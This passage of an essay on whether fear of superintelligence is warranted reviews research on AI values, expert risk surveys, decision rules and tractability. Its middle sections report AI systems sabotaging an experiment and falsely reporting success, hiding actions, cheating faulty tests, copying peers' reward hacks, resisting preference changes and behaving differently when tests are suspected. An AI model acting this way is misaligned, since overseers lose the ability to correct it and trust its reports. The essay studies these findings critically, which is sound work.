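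The models had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to having their own preferences changed.

The bias against Americans may be real, but the ratio of ten to one is less precise than it sounds because it depends heavily on the assumed curve. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving *N* lives grows as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is *e* raised to the power of (the difference in *b* divided by *a*). Halving that difference would turn a ratio of 10 into one of about 3.

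It is also unclear whether a model has one set of preferences. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it had a single ranking and equal random noise in every choice, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, broke this rule in moral dilemmas, and attributes the inconsistencies to the model having several rankings rather than one noisy ranking.

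The more important question is whether these preferences affect anything besides the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice test on seven models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund something it had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

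Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since their work won 77% of the time when they were told how important the competition was. They also took the sponsor into account. When the prize was something plainly harmful that developers train models to reject, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

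It seems that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-ranked option in over 60% of open-ended questions, but naming an option is only answering a question. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of the kind of goals the third premise requires, where an agent acts to bring about what it wants. The poorer work for harmful causes is better evidence that training can produce values that affect conduct. It is also slightly worrying, because the models sometimes did worse work when they could have openly refused.

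### Bad lessons that spread

A model trained to do one bad thing may start doing many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that did not have this effect: training on secure code, and training on insecure code presented as educational.

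Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing at OpenAI when they trained models to give bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

To find out why, they broke the network's internal activity into about two million components, called features, and looked for those that had become more active. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the corrupted models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models back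 to web pages, including many stories about villains and domination.

These results suggest that a model's dispositions are linked, much as people expect a character's traits to go together. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a customer's program probably has other bad traits. This would explain why educational examples of insecure code do no harm, since writing them for a lesson is not a sign of bad character.

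The experiments are artificial because the researchers deliberately supplied the bad examples. Wang and colleagues got milder results under more natural conditions. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become generally malicious, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. They also reversed the damage with about 200 harmless examples. That helps anyone repairing a model, but it also means a small amount of data can change a model's character for better or worse.

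### Sabotage in a simulated laboratory

Answers to questions about ruling the world are a poor guide to what a model would do with real responsibilities. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models at work in simulated companies. In one scenario, an AI lab plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment has objected on welfare grounds, and its manager has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

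Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it found that the training program would load any file with the right name from a temporary folder. It put a file of zeros there, so that the procedure appeared to work but removed nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the manager asked detailed questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never hid an action in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes stopped or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

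Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is contrived. They searched for situations in which models would misbehave, and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often such sabotage happens in ordinary use, or which company's models are safest. The sample is also small. With only 20 runs, a model that never sabotaged the experiment could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

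The scenario is still some evidence about Gemini's values. Gemini understood its instructions, and in its written reasoning it planned to "intervene subtly" because the team would notice a cancelled job and restart it. Its motive was concern for another mind, which many people would respect. A model that secretly overrules its employers for that reason is misaligned, but in a very different way from a paperclip maximiser.

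Some misbehaviour happens outside researchers' tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. We can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these incidents without knowing how many agents behaved well in similar circumstances.

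### Cheating that spreads between agents

If values were a fixed property of a model, the same model would behave roughly the same alone and alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

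Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which behaved very differently depending on what it had seen. The figures come from separate experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
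| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may read the word "accepted" as permission, which would fit the large effect of changing only the label. The record may also show agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. If agents read the label as permission, they may have decided that the rule no longer applied, as a new employee might after watching everyone else ignore it. That is less dishonest than wanting to deceive, but it means that whether an agent follows an explicit rule can depend on a single label in a file.

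Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating can also start and spread without being planted. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. Without human intervention, one agent found a flaw in the scoring system, the trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and some agents that were reluctant at first joined in under competitive pressure, while others reported the cheating.

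These results make it harder to say what a model's values are, because testing one copy at a time misses behaviour that appears only in groups. Anthropic admits it knows very little about how its agents behave with one another.

### When a model recognises a test

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good values if the model can tell it is being tested, because a model with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until the test was over. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, some models never wrote that they might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this most often, in more than half of its runs. These figures cover only what the models wrote, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

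Suppose a model with bad aims misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and recognises each test with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then passes all *n* tests with probability *r*ⁿ. With 20 tests, that is about 1 in 27,000 if *r* is 0.6, but 12% if *r* is 0.9 and 82% if *r* is 0.99. The tests are therefore almost worthless if the model recognises them reliably, but its occasional suspicion hardly matters. Assuming independence also overstates the tests' effectiveness, because 20 runs of the same scenario share the same giveaways.

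Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that, only during evaluations, it adds type hints, a kind of label, to the code it writes. The model then did so. Type hints are harmless, but the same mechanism could hide harmful behavior.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as fiction, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it would do to a real person. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. So it did not behave better when it suspected a test, though there were too few runs to read much into the difference.

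### Whether models share human values

Researchers who accept these findings disagree about what explains them. One side thinks that models trained on human writing absorb human norms. This fits Thorstad's objection to treating an agent's values as a random draw. Anthropic says human-like behaviour is so hard to avoid that its researchers wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Claude sometimes writes about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar, and one Claude model running a vending machine told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

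In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are optimistic about the many AI agents that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals and plans in plain language. They argue that such an agent acts much as if it had ordinary beliefs and desires, so people can predict what it will do. Its developers can also state a goal in words instead of trying to capture it in a reward, and they can read the agent's plans.

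The recent experiments support only part of this. In the studies by Vaid and by Lynch and colleagues, agents broke instructions written in plain language, so the written goal was not the only thing guiding them. But the researchers could read how Gemini planned its sabotage, which is an advantage as long as models write down what they are actually doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a network can learn to predict kind people without becoming kind. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an actress who learns to predict what every drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They expect that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would just be acting kind.

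In *If AIs are trained on human data*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that human data makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but they say "this doesn't help much". They argue that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target, and that a model could care about something resembling human happiness and still produce a terrible future. They expect a more advanced AI to pursue something complicated and strange instead.

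The actress analogy is a good argument against inferring kindness from kind words. It fits less well after the first stage of training, when developers stop training the network to predict many different people and instead repeatedly reward one character for its actions. The actress also had her own motives before she took the job, and nobody has shown that the same is true of a network. In practice, an AI that always played a kind character would be about as safe as a kind one, so the main question is whether it would stay in character when its situation changed or it no longer needed anyone's approval.

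The evidence here favours the pessimists more. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, training on a few thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o malicious, and a single label made most of Vaid's agents cheat. Today's models seem to understand human norms well, but they are easily led to break them. Human writing also gives models bad characters to imitate. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it far more likely that the model borrowed this from stories about AI than that training had given it such a goal.

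Current models may have no overall goals, only habits that particular situations trigger. Zhou and Ackerman's results would fit this, and such models would seem less dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) doubt that this would last. They expect any generally intelligent system to be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and a system that can plan can work out what power is good for. Habits could also be dangerous if training selects them for getting results.

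MIRI's prediction of strange goals has less support so far. The clearest evidence would be a model that kept pursuing, across unrelated settings, an aim that hardly any human or fictional character has, and none of these experiments found one. Flattery, blackmail, cheating under pressure and sabotage on principle are all things people do. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic, but that could be extreme flattery.

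The fourth premise doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. People can't verify the values of current models well enough to say how the models will act in unfamiliar situations, so those values count as unknown. But they aren't a random draw from all possible values, so current models are probably less alien than the number of possible goals would suggest. It is much less certain that this will be true of a superintelligence, especially if it learns mostly by trial and error on long tasks and less from human writing.

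## When fear of such a system is warranted

The fifth premise is that the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the stakes together warrant fear. Testing it requires some estimate of that probability. It also requires an account of what makes fear warranted, because whether something is actually harmful doesn't determine whether people have reason to fear it.

### Fitting, warranted and useful fear

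*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) sets out a distinction that most philosophers of emotion accept. Fear is *fitting* if its object is dangerous, and *warranted* if the evidence gives the frightened person good reason to think so. Whether fear is *useful* is a separate question, which depends on what it makes people do.

Suppose a hiker meets a milk snake, which is harmless but has coloured bands like those of a venomous coral snake. The hiker's fear is warranted but not fitting. It is also useful enough, since stepping back does no harm. A family living above a gas leak that nobody can smell is in the opposite position. Fear would be fitting, but it isn't warranted, because they have no evidence of danger. Fear would save them if it sent them outdoors, but might kill them if it made them turn on a light. Gas companies add a smell to the gas so that people have evidence of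 a leak in time to act.

Nobody can say yet whether fear of a superintelligence is fitting, but the fifth premise is about whether the fear is warranted, which depends on the evidence people have now. If a superintelligence is one day built and turns out to be kind, that won't show that earlier fears were foolish, just as an expert's finding that a snake is harmless doesn't show that the hiker was foolish to fear it.

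Blatter mainly discusses a puzzle that also comes up with AI. An investor's broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and the investor's phone dies before the broker can say more. The investor reasonably panics. But the investor knows that the money is already either lost or safe, so there is no remaining chance of losing it in the crash. If warranted fear requires good reason to think that the fear is fitting, the panic isn't warranted. Blatter avoids this result by defining warrant directly, so that fear is warranted if the evidence justifies a non-trivial degree of belief in harm. It is fitting if it would still be warranted given ideal information.

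People facing a newly trained model are in the investor's position, because its dispositions are already fixed in its numbers but nobody can read them. On Blatter's account, ignorance of a settled fact can still warrant fear. However, he counts any probability between zero and one as non-trivial, which would warrant at least a little fear of nearly everything. How much fear is warranted depends on the size of the probability.

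### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to build up such a probability step by step. Carlsmith estimates the chance that six claims will all be true by 2070. He gives each claim a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true, so he can multiply the six probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
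|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
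| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two figures now look low, since even fairly cautious forecasters expect full automation decades before 2070. Raising both to 95% brings the overall estimate to about 9%. Carlsmith raised his to more than 10% in 2022.

The remaining figures are harder to update. Experiments in which models cheat or sabotage their work give some support to the third claim, though those models were much weaker than the systems he has in mind. Thorstad's doubts about whether agents would pursue power to catastrophic lengths mostly concern the fifth. Halving either figure halves the result, so a reader who accepts the structure of the argument could reasonably arrive at 4% or 18%.

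Some people object to dividing the argument into steps at all. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because nearly anything can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One mistake is to forget that the probability for each stage should assume success at the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than expected, and should be given much better than even odds at the sixth. People are also reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 98%, and they overlook routes to the same outcome that skip a step.

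Small errors of this kind compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were too low by a tenth of its value, the correct answer would be about 8% instead of 5%. The bias can also favour pessimists. Someone could list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that humanity has a 33% chance of surviving. The product deserves no more trust than the least certain figure in it, but dividing a question into steps still helps because it shows where people disagree.

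Carlsmith's total also excludes some dangers, such as people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. The forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that it covers only one type of scenario.

### What experts believe

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about human extinction was conducted in October 2023, a long time ago in this field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given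 very high figures.

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before it began. When organisers polled attendees at a meeting of AI safety specialists in February 2026, the 59 whose answers were published gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, had them read memos defending those ideas, and then reported that leading thinkers agreed.

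Forecasters without a special interest in AI safety tend to give lower numbers. Users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that due to AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while specialists gave 3%. The forecasters' low estimate is probably the best evidence that the danger is small, but it is weaker because they also gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved that July.

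Other surveys appear to give different results mostly because they ask different questions. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, but a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still answer "misinformation", which is already happening. In a survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimated chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, at 21.5%, but catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most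 advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk can hold that view about policy.

People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format in which they answer. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million. Answers that vary this much with the format don't reflect a settled opinion.

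The choice of questions may also discourage some experts from taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to join the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. About 20,000 researchers were invited, and roughly one in seven answered. But being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them.

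In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find the source of the disagreement. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides rarely differed about current facts or about what is valuable. LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and that today's technology is limited, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can narrow such disagreements, but those two questions may be settled only when it is too late to act on the answer.

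The surveys don't yet establish the probability to within a factor of ten. But to dismiss the danger, someone would have to be confident that its probability is far below 1%, and neither the arguments nor expert opinion justifies that much confidence.

### Alarm inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

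*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates that colleagues then gave, along with their conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

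Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

One reason to doubt the alarm is that it can serve as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Calls for restraint can also benefit companies that are already ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) notes that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Coxon denied that the alarm was marketing and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Resigning also means giving up a salary, which makes advertising a former employer's product a less likely motive.

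A more serious problem is that these people aren't independent witnesses. They read the same essays, work in the same few buildings and often took their jobs because they already believed that AI would be enormously important. If every pair among *n* opinions has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,171 signatories are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten.

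Building AI also doesn't teach anyone how governments would react to a rogue system or how hard it is to kill eight billion people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him admitting that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The same article gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%.

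Unlike outsiders, employees know how unreleased models behave. Their reports that these models are hard to control therefore deserve more weight than their probability estimates, which are gut feelings that nobody can check. Outsiders can check the reports if companies give them access.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

Deciding what to do requires a decision rule as well as a probability. The figures in this example are invented. They give the value of each future on a scale where 0 is an existential catastrophe and 100 is a safe superintelligence with no delay.

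| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Value otherwise | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5% | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Build after more safety work | 2% | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| Never build | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The *expected value* rule multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, which here is building after more safety work. The rule doesn't always favour caution. If the extra work didn't reduce the danger, the total for delay would fall to 94, and the rule would favour building now despite a one in twenty chance of ending everything. Someone who valued a future without superintelligence at 98 instead of 60 would never build it. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines a version of this choice, in which a benevolent planner decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

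*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. It would rule out building a superintelligence even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. But it cannot rank the options if every one of them could end in extinction. That is arguably the real situation, because without superintelligence humanity might still die in a war or a pandemic that such a machine could have prevented.

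The precautionary principle has several versions, some stronger than others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong version forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, including inaction. For example, refusing to build a machine that could cure cancer also carries a risk, and nobody has shown that refusing is safe.

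In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Borrowing conditions from John Rawls, he argued that maximin is reasonable if people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and face an unacceptable outcome if they gamble and lose. The threat must also be realistic. Superintelligence meets most of these conditions, but people disagree about how much the possible gains matter. To someone with a fatal disease, they matter a great deal. Gardiner's argument therefore supports waiting a few years much more strongly than it supports never building superintelligence.

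Critics say that this sort of reasoning lets fanatics win every argument. Suppose a stranger threatens to torture a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. However small a probability you give to the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying the better bet. This problem, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is a real difficulty for reasoning by expected value, and nobody has an entirely satisfying solution.

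The objection doesn't apply to a 5% chance of extinction. People insure against house fires, which are far less likely, and few would board an aeroplane with a one in twenty chance of crashing. With 8.1 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means about 405 million expected deaths, even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. A 0.015% chance would mean about 1.2 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people killed on the world's roads each year.

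The objection regains its force for anyone who thinks the probability is closer to 1 in 15 million. The expected deaths among people now alive would then be about 540, and only an appeal to vast future populations could make AI the world's most urgent problem. The objection also has some force against someone who accepts the 5% figure but can reduce it by only a trillionth. A 5% chance therefore warrants fear, but it doesn't justify every sacrifice proposed to reduce it.

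Many people in government seem to think the risk of an AI catastrophe has already reached their own limit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers in the United States, found that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

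### How fear goes wrong

Fear can be warranted but still out of proportion to the risk. Sunstein describes *probability neglect*, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome focus on how bad it is and hardly notice how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

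Extinction is worse than an electric shock, so fear of it is probably even less sensitive to the odds. Someone terrified by a 1% chance of extinction can't become much more frightened if new evidence raises the chance to 20%, and may not calm down if it falls to 0.01%. People who find the idea silly can make the opposite mistake and treat a small probability as zero.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, worry that fear of superintelligence draws concern away from other threats. They compare it with conservation, where people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Superintelligence attracts attention as the tiger does, because everyone has heard of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Climate change is more like the mole-rat. The psychologist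 Elke Weber says people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish *intrinsic* causes of worry, meaning new evidence, from *extrinsic* ones, such as a good film. The television series *The Last of Us* made many people think about a fungus that turns humans into monsters, but no species of that fungus infects any mammal. A paper documenting infections in mice would be a reason to worry more, but another season of the series would not.

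This test is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible and say they haven't estimated how much worry it deserves. Without that estimate, a film could just as well be correcting a shortage of worry, as they think *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done for climate change. They also wrote in early 2025, when they could point out that a chatbot trained on Reddit was unlikely to know any nuclear launch codes. Since then, AI agents have hacked a company and unreleased models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, both of which are intrinsic reasons to worry more under their test.

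Agar and Vilaça also point out that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among themselves, so a few thousand specialists in AI safety take very little attention away from climate change. The image of Skynet may do more harm by misleading people about the danger than by distracting them from other problems. Someone watching for a machine that hates humanity could easily overlook a polite one that reports success on an experiment it has secretly sabotaged.

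### Fear and gentleness

Fear can also make people cruel to what they fear. Carlsmith discusses this in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, which sums up the second species argument as "scary". One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about Treadwell, saw only the indifference of nature in the bears' faces.

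Carlsmith takes the danger as seriously as Herzog does, but he doesn't think Treadwell's gentleness was the mistake. Treadwell misjudged what the bears would do and had given up carrying bear spray. People can take precautions against a creature and still treat it with curiosity and respect. Carlsmith thinks this matters even more with AI, because people are making these minds and it may be possible to wrong some of them.

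Blatter's paper allows that fear may be unfitting when what someone fears losing isn't worth valuing, such as arbitrary power over others. Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and their autonomy, and fears of losing each should be judged separately. Fear of being killed, or of losing any say in the future, concerns things that people are right to value. Fear of no longer ruling over every other mind on the planet is harder to defend, especially given how humans have treated gorillas.

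## What it means for the problem to be tractable

Fear of superintelligence is a reason to spend money and effort on the problem only if the spending would reduce the danger. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a way to measure this for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The EA Forum gives the definition as

tractability = (percentage of the problem solved) / (percentage increase in resources).

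Suppose, in a made-up example, that the chance of extinction is 10% and that doubling the effort to prevent it would lower it to 9%. A 100% increase in resources would then solve 10% of the problem, so the problem's tractability is 0.1. Even with tractability this low, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives in a population of 8 billion. If doubling the effort cost $10 billion, each expected life would cost $125, far less than governments routinely spend to prevent a road death.

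The problem in this example is still hard. If every further doubling of effort also removed a tenth of the remaining risk, halving the risk would take about 96 times the original effort. A problem can be tractable even if success is uncertain. The drop from 10% to 9% could mean that the extra work has a one in ten chance of removing the danger completely and would otherwise achieve nothing.

The calculation's weak point is the one-point drop, which nobody has measured for AI. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a rule of thumb in its title, but a factor of 100 separates 80 million lives from 800,000. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to such back-of-the-envelope estimates, warns of "illusions of tractability", where people too readily assume they can make progress on a large share of a problem. Without a measurement, the best we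 can do is look for features that tractable problems tend to have.

### Four marks of a tractable problem

Tractable problems usually divide into parts that different people can work on separately. A problem looks more tractable if a solution to one part stays useful whatever happens to the rest, and less so if every part depends on the same unanswered question. The evidence for AI is mixed. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) cites a report by safety experts that lists 18 foundational challenges for language models. People can divide up the work on such a list, but if safety required meeting all 18 challenges, and each had an independent 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only about 40%.

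It also helps if failures appear at small scale first, when they do little harm. Vaid found such a failure, without hurting anyone, in experiments where AI agents copied one another's cheating on programming problems. The problem looks more tractable if the same faults recur in stronger systems and the same repairs keep working, and less tractable if faults first appear in systems strong enough to do serious harm.

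Researchers also need to measure progress, or they can't tell useful work from wasted work. A good measure predicts how a system will behave outside the test. It is a bad sign if scores rise while behaviour elsewhere stays the same, or if models can detect that they are being tested. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* tries to measure the whole task in person-years. It concludes that making AI safe is harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. But nobody knows how much work remains, so that percentage is closer to an opinion than a measurement.

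None of this helps unless there is time to act on what people learn. Warnings that come years before the danger, and developers who are able to stop and respond, would be evidence of enough time. New models arriving faster than researchers can diagnose the faults in old ones would be evidence against it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* is fairly optimistic about the difficulty but doubts that the field will finish before superintelligence arrives, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate.

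### A fear that calculation settled

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that exploding an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller raised this with several colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

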